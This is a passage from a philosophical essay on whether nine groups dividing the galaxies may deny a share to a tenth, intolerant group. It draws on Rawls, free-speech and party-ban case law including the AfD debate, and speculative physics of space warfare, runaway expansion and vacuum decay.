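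In *Unreasonableness and Rights*, Steiner argues against Quong that forbidding unreasonable conduct is justified because such conduct violates people's just entitlements, which we have to work out independently. Political liberalism therefore presupposes a theory of distributive justice. If Steiner is right, showing that the tenth doctrine is unreasonable doesn't settle who should have the galaxies. The nine first need to know what each person is entitled to.

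Theories of justice differ on whether the tenth group is owed a share of the galaxies. If unowned things belong to whoever first puts them to use, the tenth group may keep any galaxy it reaches first, and the other nine can't reserve galaxies they haven't reached. John Locke added that anyone who takes from the common stock must leave "enough, and as good" for others, and the nine would violate this condition by taking everything. If claims to galaxies come only from agreements, the tenth group is owed nothing until the others accept a deal, but the nine have no prior claim either. If everyone has an equal claim to what nobody made, withholding a tenth of the galaxies from a tenth of the people deprives them of their share.

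Rawls's work supports a more modest claim. In his 1997 essay on public reason, he says that a reasonable liberal view of justice must ensure that all citizens have "adequate all-purpose means" to make effective use of their freedoms. Similarly, he thinks democracy requires public financing of elections because people with money would otherwise dominate politics. This is a strong argument against leaving the tenth group with nothing, but it gives only weak support for giving the group 100 galaxies. Adequate means could be far less than an equal share, since a single star like the Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity now uses.

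Having a claim to something doesn't always mean that others must hand it over at once. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says that a person shouldn't return borrowed weapons to a friend who has gone mad. The borrower may keep the weapons for now but may not sell them, because they still belong to the friend. Similarly, if the tenth group were a genuine threat, the nine could hold its galaxies in trust for its members or their descendants. They could set a date for reviewing the decision, similar to the German court's six-year limit. Because the nine would gain nothing from finding the group dangerous, their judgment would be easier to believe. The group would still lose some galaxies under a trust, since the expansion of the universe would carry them out of reach while it waited.

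### Shares for persons and shares for doctrines

Giving the tenth doctrine a share could mean two things. Its governing body might receive 100 galaxies to advance the doctrine, or each person who holds the doctrine might receive the same portion as everyone else.

Quong's argument and the German decision are most convincing against giving the doctrine itself a share. If a council received galaxies in order to bring the universe under its law, the purpose of the grant would be unreasonable from the start. The council could hardly claim that fairness to the doctrine required the grant, because only people can be deprived of food or freedom.

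Pennanen cites the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who says that respect is for persons, not their doctrines, but that these doctrines are a deep part of people's search for meaning. When a government disparages a doctrine, it implies that the people who hold it are worth less than other citizens. The ten groups could reduce this problem by giving no doctrine a share as such. All the galaxies would then go to individuals, and the tenth group's council would receive nothing, like the other nine governing bodies.

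Giving each doctrine an equal share can produce very different results from giving each person one. Suppose there are ten doctrines with a billion members each, and one galaxy for every ten million people. Each doctrine then receives 100 galaxies under either method. If the tenth doctrine splits in two over the date of a festival, equal shares for each doctrine fall to about 91 galaxies, and the two halves together receive about 182, although they have no more members than before. With personal shares, they still receive 100.

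Personal shares are also better for people who change their minds. If 200 million members left the tenth doctrine, they could take their claims to 20 galaxies with them. If the doctrine's council owned everything, they would leave with nothing, and many might stay for that reason.

Personal shares need a rule about children. If every newborn gains an equal claim to the whole stock, a group can increase its holdings by growing. If the tenth group tripled while the others stayed the same size, it would have three billion of the 12 billion people and a claim to 250 galaxies. If parents must instead provide for children out of their own shares, the group keeps 100 galaxies however much it grows. This removes the incentive to grow, but children of large families receive less because of their parents' choices.

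### Personal shares without pooling for domination

Members of the tenth group could receive personal shares, a middle option between refusing the group and giving its leaders 100 galaxies. They could combine these shares for ordinary purposes, such as building cities and temples, but not to gain the means of ruling outsiders. The same rule would apply to members of the other nine groups. This closely follows Quong's distinction, since members of the tenth group would have the same entitlement as everyone else but no right to use it to dominate others.

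A rule against pooling resources for domination would be stricter than the German decision in one respect, because it would restrict what people do with their own property. The German decision took away Die Heimat's public money but didn't stop its members from supporting it with their own. The rule resembles a ban on private armies, which most people accept even though those who raise such armies pay for the soldiers and weapons themselves.

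The rule would also have to cover individuals. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, one ten-millionth is 10,000 stars, so a fanatic with that share might be able to threaten a neighbour without pooling resources with anyone. Small incomes limit the harm that ordinary intolerant citizens can do, but personal shares this large would not.

Earmarking galaxies for peaceful uses wouldn't achieve much. Suppose the tenth group wants to use 80 galaxies for ordinary life and 20 for a war fleet, and the nine require it to use at least 60 for ordinary life. The group was going to do that anyway, so it builds the same fleet unless the requirement exceeds 80. Inspectors would also need to look at everything the group builds, and many factories and engines could serve either purpose.

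The tenth group's leaders might also tell members that the faithful must hand over their shares. A ban on such gifts would stop people from supporting their religion. The ten groups could instead let members lend their shares to a church or city and take them back later, so that a decision made at 20 wouldn't bind someone at 50. The leaders would then have to keep their followers' support, though they might try to keep it by making it dangerous to take shares back.

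A right to withdraw is therefore of little use if the leaders also control the courts, the records and every ship out. Someone the leaders don't control would have to keep a register of what each member owns and protect those who reclaim it. The members could still live together under strict religious law, but their leaders would have to let outside officials into the territory, which they might see as foreign rule.

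## What evidence of danger is enough

Members of the tenth group may have a claim to galaxies, but the other nine could suspend that claim if honouring it would endanger them. They first have to decide which losses count as danger, because people can lose a great deal, judged by their own values, without anyone threatening them.

### Which losses count as a threat

Suppose the tenth group takes its 100 galaxies and never sends a ship out of them. Its members live under a law that the other nine groups find repellent. Some people in those nine groups feel distressed whenever they think about it. Others rarely think about it, but believe the same galaxies could have held billions of freer and happier lives. Everyone in the nine groups is as safe and free as before, so the tenth group is not a genuine threat to them.

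A consequentialist, who judges arrangements only by their results, may find this too narrow. By some people's values, another group's utopia is worse than nothing. Someone who cares above all about preventing suffering might score an empty galaxy at 0 and a galaxy full of wild animals at −50. A hundred such galaxies would score −5,000, and this person sees no reason to ignore that loss just because nobody has attacked anyone.

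Rawls (1981), in *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, argues that a society may limit a basic liberty, such as freedom of thought, liberty of conscience or freedom of association, only for the sake of another basic liberty. It may not do so to increase total wellbeing or to promote an ideal of human excellence, even if the people who lose the liberty would share in the benefits.

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls imagines a majority that abhors certain religious or sexual practices so strongly that the mere thought of them makes it angry. If justice meant satisfying as many desires as possible, strong enough feelings could justify harsh laws against people who had injured nobody. But people in the original position agree to equal liberty before they know what they will come to hate. Rawls concludes that a desire has no weight against equal liberty if satisfying it requires others to give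 up theirs.

Counting distress would also favour whichever group is most upset by how others live. Suppose each of the nine groups loses 10 points from knowing how the tenth lives, and the tenth loses 60 points from knowing how each of the nine lives. The nine lose 90 points in total and the tenth loses 540. Anyone who added up only the distress would conclude that the nine should change how they live.

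Rawls's answer is less complete when the consequentialist is worried about the animals themselves. Their suffering is more than something an observer dislikes, and Rawls says his theory doesn't cover how people should treat animals. People inside the tenth share may also suffer under its law. These are reasons to consider a minimum standard for what happens inside every share, including the other nine, but they aren't evidence that the tenth group endangers its neighbours.

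### Intention, capability and imminence

Evidence of danger can concern what a group intends, what it can do, or how soon it could act. Intention and capability can exist separately, as with a prisoner who shouts threats from a locked cell or a friendly country that has a large army. American courts have spent more than a century deciding how much of each kind of evidence the state must show before it punishes political speech, and Rawls uses their decisions to develop his own view.

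In *Schenck v. United States* (1919), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the state may punish words that create a "clear and present danger" of evils Congress has a right to prevent. A week later, the Supreme Court upheld a ten-year sentence for Eugene Debs, a four-time Socialist candidate for president. Debs had said in a speech that the master class had declared the First World War for its own ends. Holmes thought it was enough that the speech's natural and intended effect would be to obstruct recruiting. In 1920, Debs received more than 900,000 votes for president while in prison.

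Justice Louis Brandeis tightened the rule in *Whitney v. California* (1927). He wrote that if there is time to answer a falsehood by discussion, the remedy is more speech, and only an emergency can justify repression. The Supreme Court loosened the rule again in *Dennis v. United States* (1951), when it upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders. It adopted Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which courts ask whether the gravity of an evil, "discounted by its improbability", justifies the restriction. The state could now restrict speech over a distant evil if that evil was grave and likely enough.

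*Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) is much stricter. Ohio had convicted Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, after he warned at a filmed rally that the Klan might take revenge on the government. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction, holding that a state may punish someone for advocating force only if his words are aimed at producing imminent lawless action and are likely to produce it. A preacher in the tenth group could therefore teach that believers must one day conquer the universe, but he would lose this protection if he urged an armed crowd to burn down a temple that evening.

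### Rawls's constitutional-crisis test

Rawls thinks *Brandenburg* is far better than what came before it, but he objects to making danger the central question. Political speech is often dangerous. For example, a democracy facing a hostile dictatorship might debate whether to begin giving up its nuclear weapons, and a wrong decision could be fatal. He thinks this danger is a reason to discuss the decision freely.

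Rawls would therefore allow a government to restrict free political speech only in a constitutional crisis, when free institutions can't work effectively or take the steps they need to preserve themselves. The restriction must also be the only way to prevent the loss of basic liberties. War doesn't automatically meet this standard. The United States held free elections in 1862–64, during the Civil War, and Rawls concludes that it has never had such a crisis. On this view, the government was not justified in suppressing the speech of Schenck, Debs or the Communist leaders.

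The test rests partly on a view about how fragile democracies are. In *Gitlow v. New York* (1925), the Supreme Court compared revolutionary speech to a spark that smoulders unnoticed and then bursts into a great fire. Rawls replies that free speech brings serious grievances into the open while a government can still deal with them. Following Locke, he thinks people don't rebel unless they have suffered serious injustice for some time and see no other remedy. On this view, widespread calls for revolution are a warning that a society may need to reform.

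Medina doubts this account of why people rebel. He points out that the leaders of revolutionary movements and terrorist groups are often not those who have suffered most, and that they may act on false beliefs. The tenth group's main complaint is that unbelievers don't live under its law. No reform could remove that complaint unless the unbelievers submitted.

Medina also thinks Rawls can't easily accept both *Brandenburg* and the crisis test. *Brandenburg* lets a state punish incitement to imminent violence at any time, whereas the crisis test seems to forbid this until democratic institutions have stopped working. One possible reply is that the two rules cover different acts. A man who sends a crowd to burn a temple is taking part in the arson, and punishing him leaves everyone free to argue for his cause. The crisis test would then apply to suppressing the argument itself. But this reply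 doesn't answer Medina's other worry, that advocacy can prepare people for violence that comes years later.

Recognising a crisis is also difficult. Rawls admits that he has no systematic way to distinguish one from an ordinary emergency, and relies on people's ability to tell the difference in historical cases. That ability may not carry over to decisions about galaxies, for which there is no historical precedent.

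Rawls designed the test for political speech, so it also fits imperfectly when the nine are deciding whether to withhold resources. Applied strictly, it would forbid them to refuse the tenth group a share on grounds of danger, since their common institutions would still be working on the day of the division. But Rawls also says that a country with a strong democratic tradition need never face such a crisis unless it is "simply overwhelmed from the outside", and once the tenth group has its own galaxies, any attack it made would come from outside.

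### *Refah Partisi v. Turkey*

European courts have been more willing to let states act early. In January 1998, Turkey's Constitutional Court dissolved the Islamist Welfare Party (Refah Partisi), whose leader, Necmettin Erbakan, had been prime minister until the previous June. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously upheld the decision in 2003.

The party's support grew quickly, from about 22% of the vote in the 1995 general election to about 35% in local elections in November 1996. A poll in January 1997 put its support at 38% and predicted that it might reach 67% about four years later. The European Court concluded that the party had a real chance of governing without coalition partners, who had until then limited what it could do.

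The judges found that some of the party's leaders wanted to introduce Islamic law and had left open the use of force, although these aims were not in its official programme. The European Court said that parties hostile to democracy have often concealed their aims until they took power, so judges may also consider what leaders say and do. If the danger is sufficiently established and imminent, a state doesn't have to wait until such a party has seized power and begun to carry out its policy.

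"Imminent" means something different here from what it means in *Brandenburg*. The danger from Refah was imminent because the party might soon have enough power to carry out its aims by law, even though it had taken no concrete steps to replace Turkey's legal system and its leaders had not told anyone to commit a crime immediately.

One of Refah's proposals resembled a division into separate shares. Erbakan had said citizens should be able to choose among several legal systems according to their beliefs. The European Court objected that this would make people's rights depend on their religion and end the state's role as a neutral guarantor of those rights. The objection would be stronger against a share where nobody could choose another law, and weaker against a division in which people can move freely between shares and a common authority protects the same basic rights everywhere.

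Dissolving the party didn't keep its politicians out of power for long. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, a former Refah mayor of Istanbul, helped found the Justice and Development Party, which won the general election in November 2002, three months before the European judgment. The new party presented itself as much more moderate than Refah. Its founders may have learned restraint from the ban or only caution, and the election result alone doesn't show which.

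### The 2017 NPD judgment

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave capability a larger role when it refused to ban the NPD, now Die Heimat, in January 2017. It found that the NPD was working systematically to end the democratic order but saw no specific and weighty signs that the party could succeed. The NPD had fewer than 6,000 members and no seats in the federal or any state parliament, and it had won 1.3% of the vote in the 2013 federal election.

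This was a change from 1956, when the same court banned the Communist Party and held that a party could be unconstitutional even with no prospect of success in the foreseeable future. Under the 2017 standard, success must at least be possible, though the danger needn't be imminent. In 2024 the court excluded the party in the 2017 case from public funding despite its weakness.

| Test | Intention | Capability | Imminence |
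|---|---|---|---|
| ***Dennis* (1951)** | Advocacy of violent overthrow | Counts towards the probability of harm | Not required |
| ***Brandenburg* (1969)** | The speaker means to cause lawless action | The words are likely to cause it | Required |
| **Rawls's crisis test (1981)** | Hostile aims are never enough | Free institutions can't protect themselves | The crisis already exists |
| ***Refah* (2003)** | Leaders' words and acts show undemocratic aims | The party could soon govern alone | Required, but the state can act before the party takes concrete steps |
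| **NPD (2017)** | Planned action against the democratic order | Weighty signs that success is possible | Not required |

Before the division, the tenth group would easily pass the 2017 test, because it has hostile aims but is too weak to achieve them. That weakness is why it accepted only 100 galaxies. But the German judges were deciding whether to leave a weak party alone, while the nine would be handing over energy and industry that might make the tenth group capable of attack. The nine should therefore judge the group by the capability it would have after the division.

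### The debate over banning the AfD

The Alternative for Germany (AfD) is far larger than the NPD ever was. It won about a fifth of the vote in the 2025 federal election and came first in Saxony-Anhalt's state election in September 2026. In early December, The Irish Times' *Germany braced* (2026) reported that Ulrich Siegmund, the AfD's leader in the state, lacked the majority he needed to become state premier. If the state parliament elects him anyway, he will be the first AfD politician to head a state government.

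Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026) explains that only three bodies can apply to ban a party in Germany: the federal government, the Bundestag (the elected parliament) and the Bundesrat (which represents the states). The Federal Constitutional Court then decides. In its 75 years it has banned only two parties, the Communist Party and, in 1952, a successor to the Nazi Party. In early December politicians were still debating whether to examine the case for applying to ban the AfD. *Schnieder will Bund-Länder-Arbeitsgruppe zu AfD-Verbot* (2026) describes a proposal for a joint federal and state working group, ahead of a meeting of state premiers on 10 December.

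Nobody doubts that the party could win power somewhere, so people mostly disagree about its aims and whether a ban would be wise. Experts who examined its programmes, parliamentary motions and officials' statements thought an application for a ban had a good chance of succeeding, according to Abendzeitung's *Gutachten* (2026). n-tv's *Ex-Verfassungsgerichtspräsident fordert Ende der AfD-Verbotsdebatte* (2026) reports that Hans-Jürgen Papier, a former president of the Federal Constitutional Court, thinks a ban has no chance and that seeking one would be unwise. Chancellor Friedrich Merz thinks a ban wouldn't solve the problem (*Merz*, 2026). Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot* cites a May 2026 poll in which 47% opposed a ban, 38% supported one and 15% were undecided.

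n-tv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026) reports that at least 1,051 jurists signed an open letter urging politicians to start proceedings to ban the AfD immediately, before it is too late. The procedure gives some basis for their worry about time. State governments cast the votes in the Bundesrat, so a party that governs a state gains some influence over whether that chamber applies for a ban. A party that controlled the Bundestag, the Bundesrat and the federal government could prevent any application against itself.

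Capability therefore presents a dilemma. A ban on a small party is easy to enforce but hard to justify. Once the party is strong enough to be dangerous, a ban would take away the chosen representatives of millions of voters, and the party may be able to block it. The nine face the same dilemma, except that they could make the tenth group much stronger in a single day.

### What waiting assumes

A rule that people must wait for imminent danger before acting is safe only if they can still stop the danger once it is imminent. *Brandenburg* meets this condition in an ordinary city. If a speaker sends a crowd to burn down a temple, the police can arrive before the fire has spread. Even if the temple burns down, the city will still have police to arrest the arsonists and courts to try them.

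Brandeis relied on a similar assumption, since more speech is a remedy only if the people who might be misled will hear it and have time to change their minds. Rawls recognises that waiting can seem irrational and even suicidal to anyone who weighs future harms against present ones. He answers that free institutions are the approved protection against future danger. This is a good answer as long as those institutions still exist and reach the people concerned when the danger comes.

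Distance shortens the useful warning because defenders can't see a fleet leave until the light from its departure reaches them. If a fleet leaves a galaxy 2.5 million light years away at 99% of the speed of light, that light arrives only about 25,000 years before the fleet does. At 99.99% of the speed of light, the defenders have about 250 years. They could do a good deal at home in that time, but help from another galaxy would arrive far too late.

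### An illustration with numbers

The following numbers are invented. Refusing the tenth doctrine a share deprives its holders of 100 galaxies. Granting the share puts the other nine groups' 900 galaxies at risk. Let *q* be the probability that the tenth group tries to seize them, and *r* the probability that the nine restrain it if it tries. If they fail, they lose all 900.

Granting the share then leads to an average loss of 900*q*(1 − *r*) galaxies, compared with 100 for refusing it. Refusal loses fewer galaxies only if *q*(1 − *r*) is greater than 100/900, or about 0.11.

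Suppose there is a 20% chance that the tenth group attacks. If later restraint would work nine times out of ten, *q*(1 − *r*) is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The other nine groups then expect to lose 18 galaxies, much less than the 100 that would be lost by refusing the tenth group a share. If the tenth group is just as hostile but later restraint could never work, *q*(1 − *r*) is 0.2 and the expected loss is 180 galaxies, more than the 100 lost by refusing.

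If the chance of attack, *q*, is 0.2, granting the share leads to smaller losses than refusing it unless the chance that restraint works, *r*, falls below about 0.44. If an attack were certain, *r* would have to be above 0.89 for granting the share to remain the better choice. When *q* is below 0.11, granting it is better even if restraint has no chance of working. The nine might therefore learn more from studying their own defences than from arguing about the tenth group's scriptures.

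They could also let the tenth group keep its share and try to raise *r* instead of refusing. If a limit on weapons raised *r* from 0 to 0.5, the expected loss would fall from 180 galaxies to 90, which is less than the loss from refusing.

The sum may make refusal look better than it is, because it leaves out any danger that remains afterward. People who receive nothing might still seize a few galaxies or find allies among the nine.

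### Why Rawls would not decide by this sum

The calculation is close to Hand's formula in *Dennis*, though the stakes are galaxies rather than political evils. Rawls compares that formula to "a maxim of decision theory". He thinks it suits a constitution that aims at the largest net sum of advantages, but he doesn't think a just constitution treats basic liberties that way.

Like the earlier sum about acting before the division, this one could justify almost anything if the stakes were large enough. If 900,000 galaxies were at risk instead of 900, a net chance of disaster of about 1 in 9,000 would justify taking everything from the tenth group. The sum also gives equal weight to a galaxy lost by the tenth group and a galaxy saved for the other nine, although different people bear the losses.

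The nine could object, correctly, that Rawls gives this protection to basic liberties, and that in his later work he doesn't count owning natural resources as one of them. This may permit unequal shares. But his second principle of justice allows economic inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged members of society, so a larger total benefit wouldn't be enough to justify them either. If the tenth group had no galaxies, its members would be the least advantaged, and the nine would have to show that refusing the group a share benefited those members.

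Rawls could still agree to restrictions when *q* is 0.2 and *r* is 0. He accepts self-preservation as a reason to restrict others, and that plausibly covers a one-in-five chance of losing everything with no means of defence. But his reason would be that the nine need protection, not that 180 is more than 100.

### The cost of misjudging harmless doctrines

The sum also leaves out some of the harm done by refusing groups that would never have attacked anyone. Besides losing their galaxies, their members suffer an injustice, and other groups may conclude that the nine will turn on them next.

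Suppose that wrongly refusing a harmless group does extra harm equal to losing *m* galaxies. The average loss from refusal is then 100 + (1 − *q*)*m* galaxies. If *m* is 100 and *q* is 0.2, this is 180 galaxies, the same as the average loss from granting the share when later restraint never works. If *m* is larger, the nine should grant the share even if later restraint never works.

Such mistakes could be common even with a fairly accurate test. Imagine 100 doctrines whose scriptures all command conquest, and suppose ten of them would actually lead to war. Investigators correctly identify eight of those ten, but they also wrongly accuse 18 (20%) of the 90 harmless ones. Only eight of the 26 accused doctrines would lead to war, so an accusation raises the probability of war from 10% to about 31%.

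If later restraint never works and *m* is zero, a probability of 31% is enough to favor refusal. If restraint works 90% of the time, 31% is far too low. The same report could therefore justify different decisions, depending on how well the nine could defend themselves.

How the nine judge other groups will also affect the evidence they get. If they refuse shares to groups with hostile scriptures, the tenth group's leaders have a reason to hide theirs, as the European Court thought undemocratic parties often did. It would then be hard to tell moderates who sincerely want to reinterpret the old texts from leaders who are only pretending. If the nine instead look for weapons, secret factories and plans to seize particular systems, the tenth group can still hide them, but hiding a fleet is harder than rewriting a creed. A group whose ambition is now only ceremonial could also clear itself by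 letting inspectors check that it has no fleet.

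## Can separation stop force and destruction

The nine groups can safely wait only if they could later stop the tenth from harming them. Whether they could depends on physics and engineering as much as on politics. A group with its own share might invade its neighbours, use up unclaimed galaxies before anyone else can settle them, or cause a disaster at home that spreads to everyone. Distance protects well against some of these dangers but hardly protects against others.

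### How holding a share changes the danger

Before the division, the tenth group buys parts and power from others and would have to build any secret army among them. Once it had its own mines, power plants and shipyards, the other nine groups could no longer weaken it by refusing to trade.

It would also be harder to watch, partly because news of it would be so old. All industry gives off waste heat, so observers could tell that it was using a great deal of energy, but they would have difficulty telling whether the heat came from a shipyard or a city.

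However, a share gives the group something to lose. In the earlier model of war, an intolerant group with a 10% chance of winning preferred peace because it already ruled one territory. If it ruled no territory, peace would be worth nothing to it, and it would fight whenever the losses from fighting, *k*, were less than 1 point.

This restrains the group only if it values its galaxies and could lose some of them in a war. Some people may care more about ending unbelief than about anything they own, and a well-defended share may be almost impossible to take away.

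### Conquest

Defence dominance is a condition in which holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it, so a weaker party can keep what it has. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that it could make the first division of space permanent. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until somebody found a better way to attack. MacAskill thinks this pattern could end once people have discovered every important technology, because nobody could then invent a weapon that upset the balance. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack at that point, their owners could keep them indefinitely. They might sell or give away some of them, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one.

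MacAskill doesn't try to show that star systems are in fact easy to defend. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, presents a physical argument that they are in a 2026 video, which draws on an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Millidge imagines a war between two neighbouring civilisations that each control a whole galaxy and have all the technology that known physics allows. They have three kinds of weapon:

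- **Lasers.** By combining the power of many stars, an attacker might deliver 10³⁵ watts to a target the size of a planet, enough to blow the Earth apart in a few thousandths of a second. The beam gives no warning because it travels at the speed of light. But an attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. It can hit a star, whose path is predictable, but not a habitat that keeps changing course at random.
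- **Projectiles.** Objects moving at close to the speed of light can steer towards a target as they approach it. At 90% of the speed of light, however, they arrive about 280,000 years after the light from their launch. The defenders don't have to destroy them, because a push sideways is enough to make them miss.
- **Invasion ships.** These have to slow down at the end of the journey, which takes a great deal of energy and makes them visible for thousands of years. They then face an enemy with all its industry close at hand.

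A prepared civilisation would take the hydrogen out of its stars, spread it among billions of moving habitats, and watch the surrounding space for intruders. Wiblin concludes that attackers would probably lose more than they gained. Each galaxy would then belong to whoever settled it first.

He makes one exception, for attackers who want to destroy a rival for its own sake. Holders of an intolerant doctrine care how other people live, so they might accept losses that would deter a conqueror who wanted only resources. Their convictions would make them more likely to start a war without improving their chances of winning it.

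An anonymous online critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, disputes much of Millidge's physics but accepts that defence probably has the advantage. Its main objection is that laser light spreads with distance. A beam of wavelength λ from a mirror of diameter *D* has a radius of about 1.22λ*L*/*D* after a distance *L*. A beam with a wavelength of one micrometre from a mirror 1,000 kilometres wide would have a radius of about 29 million kilometres after 2.5 million light years, far too wide to destroy a planet in an instant.

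According to the critique, an attacker would need a mirror of at least 10¹⁴ metres. But by the same formula, 10¹¹ metres, about two-thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun, is enough to hit a target 300 kilometres in radius. Such a laser would be much harder to build than Millidge supposed, though people with the resources of a whole galaxy might manage it by linking many smaller mirrors.

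The critique also argues that deflecting projectiles takes a lot of energy, about 10²⁰ joules for one with a mass of a billion kilograms. But accelerating that projectile to 90% of the speed of light takes more than 10²⁶ joules, so the defender would still use only about a millionth as much energy as the attacker.

Its objection to the assumption of evenly matched civilisations is harder to answer. If the tenth group settled its galaxies a million years before a neighbour settled its own, the neighbour might still have most of its industry around a few stars, where lasers could hit it. Wiblin agrees that an unprepared civilisation could suffer terrible damage. A peaceful group could prepare by scattering its habitats, but these use energy less efficiently than structures built around stars. It would have to give up some of what its galaxies could produce or leave its most productive machines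 exposed.

Nobody has fought a war in space, and people disagree about how confident to be that it would favour defence. In a July 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith said he was surprised by how often people tell him they are confident that it would. One commenter on the talk put the chance at about 80%, a personal judgment not based on any calculation, and wanted serious precautions for as long as the matter remains uncertain.

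### How large must the advantage be?

An attacker can concentrate on one galaxy at a time, so a small advantage for defenders may not be enough. Suppose all ten groups spend the same fraction of their output on war, and each galaxy has to defend itself because help would arrive too late. The tenth group could use the military output of 100 galaxies against that of one. It would fail only if taking a galaxy required more than 100 times the resources needed to hold it.

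The nine together could use the output of 900 galaxies against one of the tenth group's galaxies. If taking a galaxy required 500 times as many resources as holding it, the nine could keep everything they had. The tenth group would be safe from any one of them, but not from all nine together. This would suit the nine, since they could punish an attack without fearing one. If the ratio were 5,000, no group or alliance could conquer another.

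The higher ratio would protect the tenth group's rulers as well as the citizens of the other nine. If shares are nearly impossible to invade, nobody could carry out the forceful intervention that Rawls allows in grave cases of abuse. The ten groups would have to arrange any protection for people inside each share before dividing the resources.

The location of the shares also matters. Wiblin notes that the defender's advantage grows with distance, and that attacks across tens or hundreds of millions of light years would be almost futile. The advantage should be smaller between rivals in the same galaxy, who aim with information only thousands of years old. The other nine groups would therefore be safer if the tenth group's 100 galaxies were clustered far away than if its star systems were scattered among theirs.

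### Runaway expansion

Defence dominance protects galaxies that somebody already holds, but it also makes arriving first at unreached galaxies more valuable, because the first arrivals can keep them.

Entering this race takes very little energy. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it. The spacecraft could carry an AI and tiny robots that would build an industrial base on arrival. A group with one star could therefore compete for thousands of galaxies.

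Carlsmith worries about "locust-like" values, meaning the desire to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Most groups want resources for some further purpose. A group that wants to fill galaxies with happy people has to save enough fuel for those people, whereas a locust-like group could burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Suppose two fleets set out for a galaxy a billion light years away, one at 99% of the speed of light and the other at 98%. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, the faster fleet arrives about ten million years earlier, which gives it plenty of time to build defences.

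This is a counterexample to what the AI researcher Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is roughly that people with good values have no built-in disadvantage in a competition, because they can copy their rivals' strategy and then put the resources they end up with to better use. But people with good values can't copy the locusts' strategy, because it would burn the resources they wanted to use.

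Carlsmith distinguishes competing with a locust-like group from an ordinary wasteful race. If two groups both want to use the galaxies they reach, both would gain from a treaty that kept them from burning fuel just to stay ahead of each other. Arms races can end the same way if each side can trust the other to stop. A locust-like group gains nothing from such a treaty because it values burning fuel for its own sake, and it may also enjoy building weapons. Carlsmith compares bargaining with it to trying to cooperate with a leopard.

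A locust-like group that expected to lose a war might still agree to take 100 galaxies and leave the other 900 alone, because it would burn more that way than by fighting. But it would have no reason to slow down in the race for unclaimed galaxies, and other groups could offer it little in return except more galaxies to burn.

The tenth group wants to rule everyone, but that doesn't make it locust-like. It wants galaxies full of believers living under its law, and a burned-out galaxy is useless for that, so it could sincerely agree to a speed limit. A locust-like group, on the other hand, may not care what anyone believes, so the nine wouldn't find it by looking for intolerant scriptures.

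Such a group could also develop from a harmless one. Carlsmith thinks competition pushes groups towards valuing power and growth for their own sake, because those that do may outgrow the rest. A contemplative order might begin expanding only to protect its monasteries. After competing for a very long time, it might consist mostly of branches whose members had forgotten that purpose.

The commenter who gave the 80% estimate thinks that leaving locust-like groups unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value on average, mostly because defence might turn out not to have the advantage. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require people to restrict competition a good deal, at least against locust-like values.

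Once every galaxy has an owner and defence is strong, a locust-like group can burn only its own share. Before then, an agreement about who owns which galaxy may be hard to enforce. If a fleet reaches another group's empty galaxy first, the rightful owner will have to fight its way in against intruders who have the defender's advantage. The ten groups would do better to send guards ahead of the settlers or control who launches ships.

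### Vacuum decay

A group could also destroy other shares without sending anybody to them. Vacuum decay is the most extreme possibility physicists have considered. Our vacuum, the state of the quantum fields that fill empty space, may be metastable, meaning that its energy is only at a local minimum, like a ball resting in a hollow above a deeper valley. If one region fell into a lower-energy state, it would expand at nearly the speed of light, altering the effective laws of physics and destroying everything it reached.

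Defenders would have almost no warning of vacuum decay and nothing to shoot at. *Vacuum Decay*, an online post about a survey of physicists, compares the process to a bomb, because it releases far more energy than it takes to start and may be impossible to reverse. Someone might cause it by accident, in an experiment whose risks only some people had accepted, or build a weapon that could cause it. A new kind of life would probably not replace the old. According to the online essay *Destroying the universe*, the physicists Sidney Coleman and Frank De Luccia showed in 1980 that the region created by the decay would probably collapse into a singularity.

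Experts disagree about whether any of this is possible. For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025), Stone, Saleh and colleagues contacted 105 researchers and received 20 replies. On average, the respondents gave a 45.6% chance that our vacuum is metastable. Seven gave 70% or more, mostly because the Standard Model of particle physics predicts it. Another seven gave 10% or less, and many of them thought that model was probably wrong at very high energies. The other six answered 50%, often to say that nobody can know yet.

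Stone and colleagues then asked whether arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably induce decay if the vacuum is metastable. Eleven of the 20 answered 0%, while five gave 90% or more. The published average of 18.8% doesn't fit these answers, because five answers of at least 90% would bring the average to at least 22.5% even if everyone else had answered 0%. No average represents such a divided group very well. Multiplying the average by the answer to the first question gives a chance of very roughly one in ten that anybody could ever cause decay.

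Several people who answered 0% argued that vacuum decay would already have happened if it could be triggered, because the early universe was extremely hot and dense and natural events since then have probably matched anything people could try. This argument is weaker than it looks, because nobody could be alive to observe a region that decay had destroyed. Those who gave high answers thought a determined civilisation could eventually do anything the laws of physics allow, and suggested using particle accelerators as wide as the Sun or artificial black holes. *Destroying the universe* falls between these views. It gives about a 90% chance that we live in a false vacuum, but judges that even a civilisation with a whole galaxy probably couldn't trigger its decay.

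Stone and colleagues emphasise that the survey has no bearing on the safety of today's physics experiments. Some physicists declined to take part because they feared that journalists would suggest otherwise. The same fear may have led some respondents to give lower answers.

Only very great distances would protect anyone from vacuum decay. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, neither light nor vacuum decay that starts in one galaxy today could ever reach another that is now more than about 16 billion light years away. Groups that left the Milky Way in opposite directions could therefore settle permanently out of one another's reach. But gravity holds nearby galaxies together in clusters, so a dangerous group's closest neighbours would never be protected this way.

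### Self-replicating machines

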